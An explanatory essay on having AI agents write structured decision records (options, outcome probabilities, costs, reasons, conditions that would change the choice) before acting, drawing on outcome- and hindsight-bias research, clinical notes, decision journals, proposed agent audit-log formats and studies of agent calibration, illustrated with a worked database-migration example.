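# Recording an AI agent's probabilities, alternatives and reasons before it acts, to tell bad luck from bad judgment

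## Why an outcome alone cannot show whether a decision was good

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task by taking its own actions, such as running commands, editing files or spending money. An ex-ante decision record is a short structured entry that the agent writes before it acts. It lists the options the agent saw, the probability it gave to each named outcome, the reasons for its choice, and the information it had. The software around an agent usually also keeps a trace, which is an automatic log of model calls and tool calls with their inputs and results. A trace is good evidence of what the agent did, but much weaker evidence of what it expected to happen or what else it could have done. Without that information, a reviewer investigating a failure has little evidence besides the failure itself for judging the decision.

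A decision record lets a reviewer separate judgment from luck. A decision is a choice among options, and its outcome is what happens afterwards. Judgment is the quality of the decision given what the agent knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it acted. Luck is the part of the outcome that chance determined after that. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) notes a similar standard in the law of many countries, which allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. The distinction is old. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes a complaint from 1662 that people condemn judging an act by its results but seldom avoid doing it.

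### A database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent can migrate at once, with a 5% chance of a failure that costs the company $20,000. Or it can run the migration on a copy first, which costs $400 and cuts the chance of the same failure to 0.5%. People usually compare such options by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

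| Option | Certain cost | Chance of a $20,000 failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate at once | $0 | 5% | 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Test on a copy first | $400 | 0.5% | $400 + 0.005 × $20,000 = $500 |

Migrating at once is the worse choice by $500 on average, but it succeeds 95 times in 100, and each success saves the company the $400 that a test would have cost. An owner who looks only at results will therefore see the worse choice do better nearly every time. The results also don't include the figures that make it worse. If a failure cost $5,000 instead of $20,000, skipping the test would be the better choice (an expected loss of $250 against $425), even with the same successes and failures.

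When the better of two options usually pays less than the other, rewarding results can encourage the worse choice. The economist Moritz Loewenfeld designed an experiment with such options. Participants acting as agents choose between two lotteries on behalf of a principal, the person they act for, and the clearly better lottery pays less than the other in most states of the world. The principal sees the choice and which state occurred, then decides whether to award a bonus. Loewenfeld's model predicts that principals can end up rewarding the choice they like less. An AI agent that learns from its own results can likewise come to favor the worse option.

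### What a reviewer can infer from a result

Results are still evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, fixes how much. Suppose that half of all agents test first and half migrate at once, and that a reviewer knows how a migration ended but not which way the agent went. In 2,000 migrations the expected counts are these:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
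|---|---|---|---|
| Migrated at once | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Tested first | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| All | 55 | 1,945 | 2,000 |

Of the 55 failures, 50 follow a skipped test. Of the 1,945 successes, 950 do. Written out:

P(skipped | failure) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 91%

P(skipped | success) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.995) = 49%

A failure raises the chance that the agent skipped the test from 50% to 91%, because failure is ten times as likely after a skipped test as after a test (5% against 0.5%). A success lowers that chance by only about one point, because success is almost equally likely either way (95% against 99.5%). A reviewer who sees only results would need to see the same agent succeed 48 times in a row to be 90% sure that it tests.

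A reviewer who faults the agent after every failure and approves after every success would be wrong in 955 of the 2,000 cases, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Of those errors, 5 are sound decisions that failed by chance and 950 are poor decisions that succeeded. With numbers like these, a decision record is far more useful for identifying poor decisions that succeeded than for defending sound ones that failed, even though the second use is more obvious.

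Baron and Hershey's terms help describe what this reviewer lacks. Actor information is what only the decision maker knows when deciding. Judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating, which here means the outcome. Joint information is what both know. In the migration case, a trace may already show that the agent ran no test, which makes that fact joint information. The 5%, the grounds for it, and whether the agent considered a test at all may still be actor information. The less of this the judge has, the more the judge must rely on the outcome, which Baron and Hershey accept as reasonable. If all that anyone knows about a space shuttle launch is that it ended in an accident, a fair first hypothesis is that the decision was made badly.

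A truthful decision record gives the reviewer information that only the agent had. Suppose the record shows that the agent considered testing the migration on a copy, estimated that the test would cost $400, put the chance of failure without it at 5%, and migrated at once. The reviewer can then work out the expected loss of each option and see that skipping the test made it $500 higher. Because the reviewer knows all this before hearing whether the migration failed, the outcome adds nothing about the quality of the choice.

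An outcome can still be evidence about other matters. If 5% may be the wrong failure rate for migrations of this kind, a failure is a reason to raise the estimate next time. In Baron and Hershey's illustration, someone who has no idea how many cards in a deck are red learns a little from each draw, but someone who knows the deck is an ordinary one learns nothing. An outcome can also cast doubt on the record, if the reviewer has some reason to think the record false or incomplete. A failure may lead the reviewer to a warning in documentation that the agent never opened, which bears on what the agent could reasonably have found out. But the warning was also there on the 95 occasions in 100 when nothing went wrong, so a reviewer who looks for it only after failures is again judging by outcomes.

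### Judges who know the odds

Baron and Hershey studied how people actually judge a decision when they know everything the decision-maker knew. They use the term "outcome bias" for rating the same decision differently because of how it turned out.

In the first experiment in Baron and Hershey's "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (1988), 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated the quality of thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the man recovers in one version and dies in another. Each student rated both versions, which were far apart in the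 sequence. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, decisions that turned out well were rated 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understates how much outcomes affect ratings.

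Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still showed the bias, and so did each of the four students who said they had kept the outcome out of their ratings.

A student might have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than the case description said, in which case the outcome would have been fair evidence. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel in a later experiment and told raters that the decision maker had no further information. In one case, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale that now ran from −30 to 30, raters gave this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Outcomes that never happened also affected the ratings. When the man took the sure $200 instead, raters gave his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing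 and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. This is a problem for decision records, because a list of rejected options gives the reviewer more hypothetical outcomes to be swayed by.

The bias also affected forecasts. Raters predicted slightly higher future competence for physicians whose decisions had turned out well, by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, although they knew that someone else carried out the procedures. In the last experiment of the series, the bias overrode better evidence. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class to imagine a fellow student who draws cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. The student draws first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then from an ordinary deck. Changing decks is sensible after a black card from the unknown deck, but there is a good argument for staying after a red one. A student who loses both draws has therefore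 decided better than one who wins both. Among class members who read of two wins, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who read of two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Twenty students are a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly state the percentage of patients who die from the operation. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. It was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient,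 and by convention 0.8 is a large effect.

Among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect of the outcome was still d = 0.64, though with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the other participants thought that outcomes should count, unlike the few students Baron and Hershey had asked. "Bias" is a slightly odd word for what these participants did, since they were applying a standard they believed in, though a bad one. Neither experiment included a group that rated the decision without being told an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings more than failure lowers them.

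Giving judges the probabilities does not remove the bias. Participants in all these studies knew the options, odds and stakes, which a decision record is supposed to supply, and still rated the unlucky decision lower. *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) tested two other remedies in an experiment where judges could see exactly how much effort an agent had made, and both failed. Judges who could choose whether to learn how the luck had turned out did not avoid the information, and having independent third parties judge instead did not help. A reviewer who already knows the outcome when opening a decision record is in much the same position as these judges.

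### Hindsight

Outcome bias occurs even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. When the judge has to estimate them, hindsight bias also occurs, because people who know that an event happened think it was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey separate the two biases by whether the outcome affects the rating of the decision directly or by changing the judge's estimate of how probable the outcome had been.

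*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. Some also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened. All of them then estimated how probable each ending had been in light of the account. In one group, students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. The corresponding figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, the reported ending received a higher probability from students who were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

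Fischhoff's next two experiments come closer to what a reviewer does. He asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the gap was still 9.2 points. He asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, and the gap was 8.7. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave far more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after "sharp reverses" than students who believed that the Gurkhas had won. A reviewer who reads a long trace after a failure runs the same risk, because one of the hundreds of log lines will have pointed to the fault and will now look like a warning.

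Writing the probability down beforehand lets a reviewer check the estimate without relying on memory, which can change once the outcome is known. In another study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened. A written record doesn't show whether the estimate was reasonable, though. Roese and Vohs describe misremembering a forecast as the lowest of three levels of hindsight bias. Above it are the sense that the event had to happen and the sense that one could have foreseen it. After a failure, a reviewer who reads that the agent had put the chance of failure at 5% may still feel that the agent should have known better.

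The evidence still favors a real hindsight bias, though its size seems to depend a good deal on how the experimenter puts the question. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on the bias by 2012, but direct repetitions of Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants (d = 0.60) and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff's students were. In a 2022 experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who began with hindsight instructions gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.9%, then 49.2% under foresight instructions.

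### When judging by outcomes is fair

Outside the laboratory, someone judging a decision rarely knows all the odds, and researchers have disagreed about such cases. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, asked officers of the Israel Defense Forces to evaluate four versions of one military decision. The decision maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what was appropriate, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and thought they came from a better decision process.

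Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that research had not shown judging by outcomes to be a bias. Their 1988 paper already contained the reasoning. If a judge does not know what probabilities the decision maker had in mind, learning that a bad outcome occurred can properly raise the judge's estimate of how probable the decision maker thought it was. To demonstrate a bias, an experimenter has to rule out that inference, for example by using a roulette wheel, where the probabilities are known.

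Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of concluding that it rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet. The probabilistic version concludes that a decision was probably poor because poor decisions tend to fail and this one failed. Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether those people are biased. *The outcome effect* (Mertins, Salbador and Long, 2013), a review of accounting research, still lists several views on this second point. The point may well hold for psychologists, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to keep an agent in service.

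The migration example partly supports both sides on the logical point. A failure always raises the probability that the agent skipped the test, whatever the starting figure, because failures are more common after skipped tests. This supports Hershey and Baron, who need only show that the outcome can be relevant. But the increase may not be enough to make a skipped test likely. If only 5% of agents skip the test, a failure raises the probability from 5% to 34%, and about two in three failures are still bad luck after a sound decision. Lipshitz's criticism applies to anyone who concludes that a skipped test is likely just because the failure made it more likely than before.

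*Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes* (Peecher and Piercey, 2008) tested whether people rely too much on outcomes when they judge auditors whose audits ended badly. It compared people's judgments of negligence with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the same people's prior beliefs. People were too harsh when the Bayesian probability of negligence was fairly low and too lenient when it was high. A follow-up paper, *Judging Auditor Negligence*, reports that the harshness appears below 40%. A figure from auditing is only a rough guide for AI agents, but if the pattern carries over, an owner whose agents nearly always test will tend to blame them too readily after a failure, when the correct probability of negligence is 34%. If half the agents skip the test, that probability is 91%, and the owner is more likely to be too lenient.

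## What to write down before acting

To let a reviewer judge a decision without relying on its outcome, the record needs seven fields: the decision and its deadline, the information available, the options, a probability for each named outcome, how bad each outcome would be, the reasons, and what would change the choice. Investors and doctors have long written down several of these. Most published designs for agent logs have no field for the probability of an outcome, though the calculation in the migration example depends on it.

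### A complete record and a poor one

The table shows two records for the database migration, which add some invented details to the earlier figures. The first agent decides to test on a copy, and the second migrates immediately.

| Field | Complete record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | How to move the customer database to the new system. Written Saturday 14:10. The maintenance window closes Sunday 06:00. A test takes five hours and the migration three, so a test must start by 22:00. | "Migrating the customer database now." |
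| Information at hand | Migration guide, version 3.2, read in full. Log of 40 similar migrations: 2 failed, both from mismatched data types. Backup finished 13:40; nobody has tried restoring it. | Nothing |
| Options | (A) Migrate at once. (B) Test on a copy, then migrate. (C) Wait a week: $1,500 to keep the old system running, no less risk. (D) Ask the database administrator: no reply likely before Monday. | Nothing |
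| Probability of each outcome | "Failure" means that any customer record is missing or altered in the new database. A: 5%. B: 0.5%, assuming a test catches nine faults in ten. Comparing the two databases on Monday at 09:00 will settle it. | "Should be fine, high confidence." |
| Cost of each outcome | Failure: $20,000. Test: $400. Expected loss: A $1,000, B $500. | Nothing |
| Choice and reasons | B, because it costs $500 less on average. Strongest reason against: the 5% rests on only two failures, and the true rate may be too low to justify a test. | Nothing |
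| What would change the choice | A failure rate below 2.2% without a test, or a failure cost below about $8,900. | Nothing |

A record of the decision and its deadline lets a reviewer see what the agent was choosing and how long it had. Without this record, the reviewer has to search a long trace for the choice. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for scientific agents, points out that when a choice is embedded in a model's generated reasoning, someone has to identify the alternatives and the criterion before anyone can assess the choice. The deadline also affects what the agent could reasonably have found out. At 14:10 there was time for a five-hour test, but at 23:00 there would not have been.

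The information field should list what the agent actually read, so that a reviewer can check what it knew. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, design agent records this way. Their records identify the document excerpts that entered the model's input and leave out those it could have looked up but didn't. If a warning later turns up in a manual, the reviewer can see whether the agent had opened that manual. Pointers to documents are usually enough if they include a version number. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, describes a similar practice in which the software around the model stores each decision with its goal, its constraints and references to the evidence. When an agent decides to recompute a growth rate in a report, for example, the entry shows which figures it compared and why it thought them comparable.

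A list of the options an agent considered shows whether it never thought of testing or thought of it and decided against it. The agent's trace may look the same in both cases, but in the first it needs a better way of generating options and in the second a better way of weighing them. The list should include waiting, asking a person and gathering more information, because an agent intent on finishing a task can easily overlook options that don't advance it. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, includes the last two in its format. Before each action, an agent declares whether a person's judgment is unnecessary, recommended or required, and if it is required, the action is held until a person decides. The agent can also label an action as intended to reduce uncertainty.

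The probability shows a reviewer how much risk the agent thought it was taking. It needs an outcome defined so clearly that two people who disagree about the decision would still agree on whether the outcome occurred. "Should be fine" is too vague, because if the migration finishes on time but garbles 200 addresses, the second agent can still maintain that things were fine. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents build models to forecast financial returns, and each agent states the probability that its model will beat a benchmark, the historical average return, over 360 months of data it has not seen. These claims were specific enough for the researchers to measure how overconfident the agents were.

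"High confidence" is also too vague to show whether the second agent chose well, because many people would use it for either a 99% or an 80% chance of success. At 99%, migrating at once has an expected loss of $200, compared with $420 for testing first (the $400 test plus a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000), so the agent was right to skip the test. At 80%, the expected losses are $4,000 without a test and $800 with one, so skipping it was a serious mistake.

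The record should also include a probability for each rejected option, since the reviewer has to compare these options with the chosen one. Those figures are harder to check later. The first agent's 5% for migrating at once can't be checked directly in this case, because the agent tested first. For probabilities that can be checked, the record should link each forecast to its result. *DreamLedger* (2026), a system for agents that plan with a learned simulator of the world, links each prediction to the decision that relied on it and to what happened when the agent carried out its plan.

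To judge whether a risk was worth taking, a reviewer needs to know how much harm it could have done. A reviewer who has to guess this afterwards will probably base the guess on the damage that occurred, which lets the outcome influence the judgment.

The reasons explain why the agent preferred one option. The strongest reason against the choice is often more informative than the reasons for it, because a language model can easily produce an argument for whatever it has already chosen. A reviewer can judge why the agent went ahead despite an objection if the agent wrote down both the objection and its explanation. When an unrecorded objection later proves correct, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent overlooked it or weighed it and dismissed it. The recorded reasons also may not be the ones that influenced the choice, which is a separate problem.

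The last field shows how wrong the agent's estimates would have to be before its choice became the wrong one. Let p be the chance of failure without a test and L the cost of a failure. If a test catches nine faults in ten, testing is worth its price when

p × L > $400 + 0.1 × p × L

which simplifies to p × L > $444. With a loss of $20,000, the test pays for itself if p is above 2.2%. With p at 5%, it does so if the loss is above about $8,900. A reviewer who thinks that 3% was a better estimate than 5% can therefore criticize the estimate and still accept the decision. Without this field, two reviewers may argue at length over a figure that makes no difference to the choice.

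*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) formally defines a justified action as the command, the alternatives the robot considered, the rationale and the conditions under which it would have acted differently. When a robot stops for a pedestrian, the entry records why it stopped and what would have made it continue. Recording these conditions can also help the agent while it works. If the first agent learns at 16:00 that a failure would cost only $5,000, one of its recorded conditions has been met and it should reconsider.

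### Decision journals

People who want to improve their own judgment sometimes keep a decision journal, a personal record of their decisions. Much of the popular advice about these journals traces back to a conversation reported in Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin*. Mauboussin, an investment strategist, asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what single thing an investor could do to perform better, and Kahneman told him to buy a cheap notebook and keep track of his decisions. In Mauboussin's description, the investor writes down what they expect to happen, why they expect it and, optionally, how they feel. He says this helps counter hindsight bias and can also expose a lucky success, such as a stock that rises for reasons quite different from those the investor had in mind.

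That advice covers only two of the seven fields, the expected outcome and the reasons. It is also secondhand, and it is hard to know how much of the wording is Kahneman's, because the Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* attributes to him a quotation very close to Mauboussin's own explanation.

Published templates are more detailed. Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* has places for the situation, the alternatives seriously considered, why the writer rejected them, the range of outcomes, and "actual probabilities" for each. It warns that vague terms let people reinterpret their predictions when they look back. The Alliance for Decision Education's template has the writer complete the sentence "I was xx% sure that my decision would result in . . ." Both templates also have a place for the writer's mood or physical state. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably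 the version of its model and instructions, which Vispute and Kadam include in their records. Neither template has a field for the test and date that will settle the outcome. This omission matters less when the same person makes and reviews the forecast and nobody else has to accept the result.

There is very little direct evidence that keeping a journal improves decisions. The closest randomized trial tested a tool that has users do some of the same work. Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle (*Decision Advisor*, 2024) recruited people online who were facing a real decision. The tool led one group through listing options, estimating the probabilities of their consequences and comparing expected values. The control group stated only the decision, the number of options and the option they favored. Of the 381 people who reached a decision, 194 answered a follow-up survey once they knew how it had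 turned out.

The control group was happier, with an average score for satisfaction minus regret of 2.38, against 2.0 for people who had used the tool. The difference was statistically significant and came mostly from regret. Tool users also agreed more strongly that they had postponed the decision for too long. Clearer Thinking, the organization behind the tool, accepted that the original version was unhelpful and released a revised one without promising that it works.

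The trial is weak evidence about whether the tool's users decided well or badly. Satisfaction depends partly on luck, and someone who has just listed five alternatives may have more to regret. About half the participants also dropped out before the follow-up. Still, the trial provides no good evidence that a form with options and probabilities helps people choose better. The case for journals rests mainly on evidence that people misremember their forecasts. An agent's decision record can still be useful to a reviewer even if writing it doesn't improve the decision.

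### Clinical notes

Doctors' notes are a better model in one respect, since doctors write them for other people to read and act on. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, describes the common SOAP format, which Larry Weed devised about half a century ago. The letters stand for its four headings. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, such as stomach pain, and "Objective" covers what the clinician observes or measures, such as tenderness when they press on the abdomen. "Assessment" is the clinician's view of what is wrong, and "Plan" is what to do next.

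The assessment contains a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with the reasoning behind the order. It should also include diagnoses that are less likely but could harm the patient. The equivalent for an agent is to name the rare, harmful outcome even when a routine one is far more probable. The plan gives the reason for each test and, ideally, the next step for a positive result and for a negative one. This is a version of the field for what would change the choice, with the advantage that the clinician commits to a response before seeing the result.

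Ranking the possible outcomes is less informative than giving their probabilities. Success is the most likely outcome whether an agent migrates the database at once or tests it first, so a ranked list would look the same for both options. It wouldn't show the difference between a 5% and a 0.5% chance of failure, and the choice depends on that difference.

Clinicians often record a diagnosis without saying how certain they are. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined 850 admission forms from the Royal London Hospital. Of the 420 forms with a single diagnosis, 309 (74%) expressed no uncertainty, and none called the diagnosis definite or confirmed. Some of these cases were probably straightforward, but a later reader can't tell which doctors were sure and which had doubts they didn't write down. Chen and colleagues describe the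 recording of uncertainty as "ad hoc, implicit and discretionary" and suggest adding a certainty rating from 1 to 10 to the form. An agent's record has the same weakness if the probability field is optional.

Records of cases that went wrong often list no alternatives. *Types and origins of diagnostic errors in primary care settings* (2013) used unexpected return visits to find diagnostic errors, then reviewed the patients' medical records. In 81.1% of the cases, the notes had no differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), according to I.M. Matters (2013), a publication of the American College of Physicians. The study looked only at errors, so it can't show that the omission made them more likely. Notes for correct diagnoses may lack a differential just as often.

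American doctors also have a financial reason to write down options they rejected. The American Medical Association's *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Code and Guideline Changes* (2022) explains how doctors choose a billing code based on the complexity of their decision making. Tests and treatments that they considered but didn't select after discussing them with the patient may count toward that complexity, such as hospital care for someone with advanced dementia whose goal is comfort. The guidelines require doctors to document their reasoning about tests they considered but didn't order.

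### What the agent proposals record

The most detailed design for agents is the Agent Execution Record, by Vispute and Kadam of Oracle. For each step, the agent writes an intent (why it is taking the action), an observation (what it concludes from the result) and an inference (how that conclusion affects its strategy). In their example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database. It first checks whether the database's name leads to the right network addresses, to rule out that cause. It finds the addresses healthy and moves on to the listeners, the programs that accept incoming connections. One listener is down, so the agent concludes that it has found the immediate cause but not the underlying one.

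At that point the agent writes a second version of its plan, which points to the step that prompted the revision. It traces the fault to a machine that ran out of memory and writes a verdict that lists the steps supporting the diagnosis, the explanations it rejected, the evidence against each, and an overall confidence score. This is a good record of an investigation, but the score concerns what caused a past fault. The verdict also recommends restarting a service on the affected machine, and the design has no field for the probability that the restart will work or for what happens if it doesn't.

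FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, sets out four tiers of logging in its guidance *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*. Tier 1, the second lowest, records enough to reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 2, for systems with significant business impact, has agents generate and log explicit reasoning before they call a tool, with confidence scores and an analysis of alternatives "when feasible". The detailed guidance calls for entries on why an agent chose a tool, why it rejected the others and how it set the parameters. It also mentions risk-benefit calculations, which are close to the cost field, but it doesn't mention a probability for a named outcome.

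Other designs leave larger gaps:

- Sato requires a goal, a reason and a confidence level before every action. The draft complains that existing systems don't capture why an agent chose an action over its alternatives, but it has no field for those alternatives either.
- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another internet draft, stores only the number of alternatives considered. For the reasoning it stores a hash, a short code computed from a text. A reviewer can use the hash to check that a copy of the reasoning is genuine but can't recover the reasoning from it.
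- Agno's *Decision Log*, part of a working agent framework, has fields for reasoning, alternatives and confidence. It later adds whether the outcome was good, bad or neutral, with no separate rating for the decision. The agent decides which choices are significant enough to log.
- *Think Before You Act* (2026) logs the intended action, the rules that apply and the agent's reasoning about whether they permit it. If a company permits both ways of migrating its database, such an entry can't show which was wiser.

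| Source | Options not taken | Number in the record | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnam Street | Yes, with reasons | Probability | Each projected outcome |
| Alliance for Decision Education | Yes | Percentage | The expected result of the decision |
| StatPearls | Other diagnoses, ranked | None | |
| Vispute and Kadam | Rejected explanations, with evidence | Confidence score | The final verdict |
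| FINOS | Yes, when feasible | Confidence score | The decision |
| Sato | No | Confidence from 0 to 1 | Whether the action is appropriate |
| Sharif | Only how many | Optional confidence from 0 to 1 | Not specified |
| Agno | Yes | Confidence from 0 to 1 | Not specified |

Only the two journal templates, which are meant for people, include the probability of an outcome. An agent's confidence that an action is appropriate is a poor substitute. Suppose an agent can try to recover a damaged disk by a method that works 40% of the time or by one that works 10% of the time, at the same cost. It should be very confident in choosing the first, even though the recovery will probably fail. If it writes "confidence 0.95" and the recovery fails, a reviewer may conclude that the agent was overconfident, when it chose the better method and correctly expected it to fail. No later event settles whether the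 action was "appropriate", and the reviewer can't multiply the score by the loss from a failure to get an expected loss.

### Rebuilding reasons from a trace

This record is needed because, Vispute and Kadam argue, a reviewer can't reliably recover the agent's reasons from its trace when something goes wrong. They imagine two runs of the database investigation. In run A, the agent checks the listeners because it is working through every layer of the system in order. In run B, it checks them because it noticed "TNS" in an error message, which points to a listener fault. The tool calls and results are identical in both runs, so they don't reveal which reason the agent had. Vispute and Kadam add that a tool's raw output doesn't show how the agent interpreted it, and that a change of strategy may never appear in the agent's text.

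The example works only if neither agent wrote down its intent. Vispute and Kadam assume that the reviewer has the full text of every model response, so if the agent in run B wrote that it had noticed "TNS", a reader could tell the runs apart. They concede that it is logically possible to extract reasons later, but argue that this won't in general produce faithful entries in a standard form that an analyst can compare across thousands of runs. They also object that an intent found in a trace may be a rationalization, but accept that this applies equally to an intent the agent enters in a field. They have not yet tested the argument. Their planned evaluation includes having experts rate the stated intent in 50 randomly chosen steps.

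A language model may be able to fill in the facts and actions on the standard form after the agent has finished. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a model reads a finished trace and fills in a ledger with seven fixed sections, including the actions that changed something, their results and the limits the user set. But the ledger has no section for rejected options or intent, and its instructions restrict the model to facts, so the paper offers no evidence that a model could recover reasons the same way.

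The argument is stronger for options and probabilities than for the intents in the original example. Suppose one agent considers testing the migration and rejects it, while another never thinks of testing. If neither writes this down, both traces will contain a migration without a test, and a reader can't tell the two agents apart. Similarly, if an agent never estimated the chance of failure, its trace will contain no estimate. Even when an agent does consider options and probabilities, its reasoning may be missing from the trace because some model providers hide the model's internal reasoning, as FINOS points out.

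With an AI agent, unlike a person, a reviewer who has saved the inputs can rerun the same model up to the moment of decision, withhold the outcome, and ask for the probability of failure. Vispute and Kadam propose a related technique, "mock replay", which feeds recorded tool results to a different model or prompt to see whether it reasons differently. Replaying the original model would keep hindsight out of the estimate, which makes it a useful check on a suspicious record, but it requires complete inputs and a model version that is still available. The reviewer's question can also prompt an answer that wasn't part of the original reasoning. An agent that never considered testing before it acted may well list it when asked what the options were.

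## Obtaining a usable probability from the agent

A language model will nearly always give a probability when asked for one. The number is useful to a reviewer only if it roughly matches how often the outcome occurs and differs between safe and risky cases. In published tests, AI agents have overestimated their chances of success, often by a wide margin, though their estimates usually give some indication of which tasks are harder. It is much easier to use past results to correct the overestimate than to improve how well the estimates rank tasks by difficulty.

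### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and discrimination is how well those probabilities rank successes above failures. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 database migrations. Half involve simple databases, where migrating without testing first fails 1% of the time, and half involve complex ones, where it fails 9% of the time, so the average is still 5%. A failure costs $20,000, and a $400 test catches 90% of faults. As before, the test is worth paying for when the chance of failure is above 2.2%.

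| Agent | Stated risk, simple | Stated risk, complex | What it does | Average loss per migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated only | 5% | 5% | Always tests | $500 |
| Discriminating only | 0.1% | 0.9% | Never tests | $1,000 |
| Both | 1% | 9% | Tests complex databases | $390 |

The agent that always states 5% is right on average, but it runs tests that simple databases don't need. The agent that states 0.1% and 0.9% ranks the databases correctly by risk, but its figures are ten times too low, so it never tests anything. Recorded probabilities need to be both right on average and higher for riskier databases, because the decision to test depends on whether each migration's risk is above 2.2%.

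Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher stated probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The agent that always states 5% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other two both have 0.71, since only the order of the estimates matters. Even an agent that knows the exact risk of each kind of database can't do better than 0.71 here, because which complex migrations fail is a matter of chance.

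A simple measure of calibration is overconfidence, the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate. Expected calibration error, a more thorough measure, is the average gap between stated and actual success within bands of similar estimates, weighted by the number of estimates in each band. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination (how well the estimates separate successes from failures) and is more useful for scoring many records.

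### Completing the task and causing harm

The chance that an agent completes a task is different from the chance that it causes a particular harm. An agent migrating a database can run out of time and restore the old one, failing without damage, or it can finish on schedule after corrupting 200 addresses.

Suppose 10% of migrations run out of time harmlessly, and another 5% finish but damage customer records, causing a $20,000 loss. An agent that writes "90% chance of completing the migration" is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer who multiplies the other 10% by $20,000 will get an expected loss of $2,000 instead of the correct $1,000. The form should therefore name the harm and include a separate field for its probability.

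Most research concerns agents' estimates of whether they will complete a task, which a benchmark's automatic tests can check. The results are only indirect evidence of how well agents estimate the risk of rare harms. If an agent states a 99% chance of avoiding damage when the true figure is 95%, it is overconfident by 4 percentage points, which would be an excellent result in the studies below. But it has put the risk of damage at 1% instead of 5%, so its estimates of the risk and the expected loss are both one-fifth of the true values.

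### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

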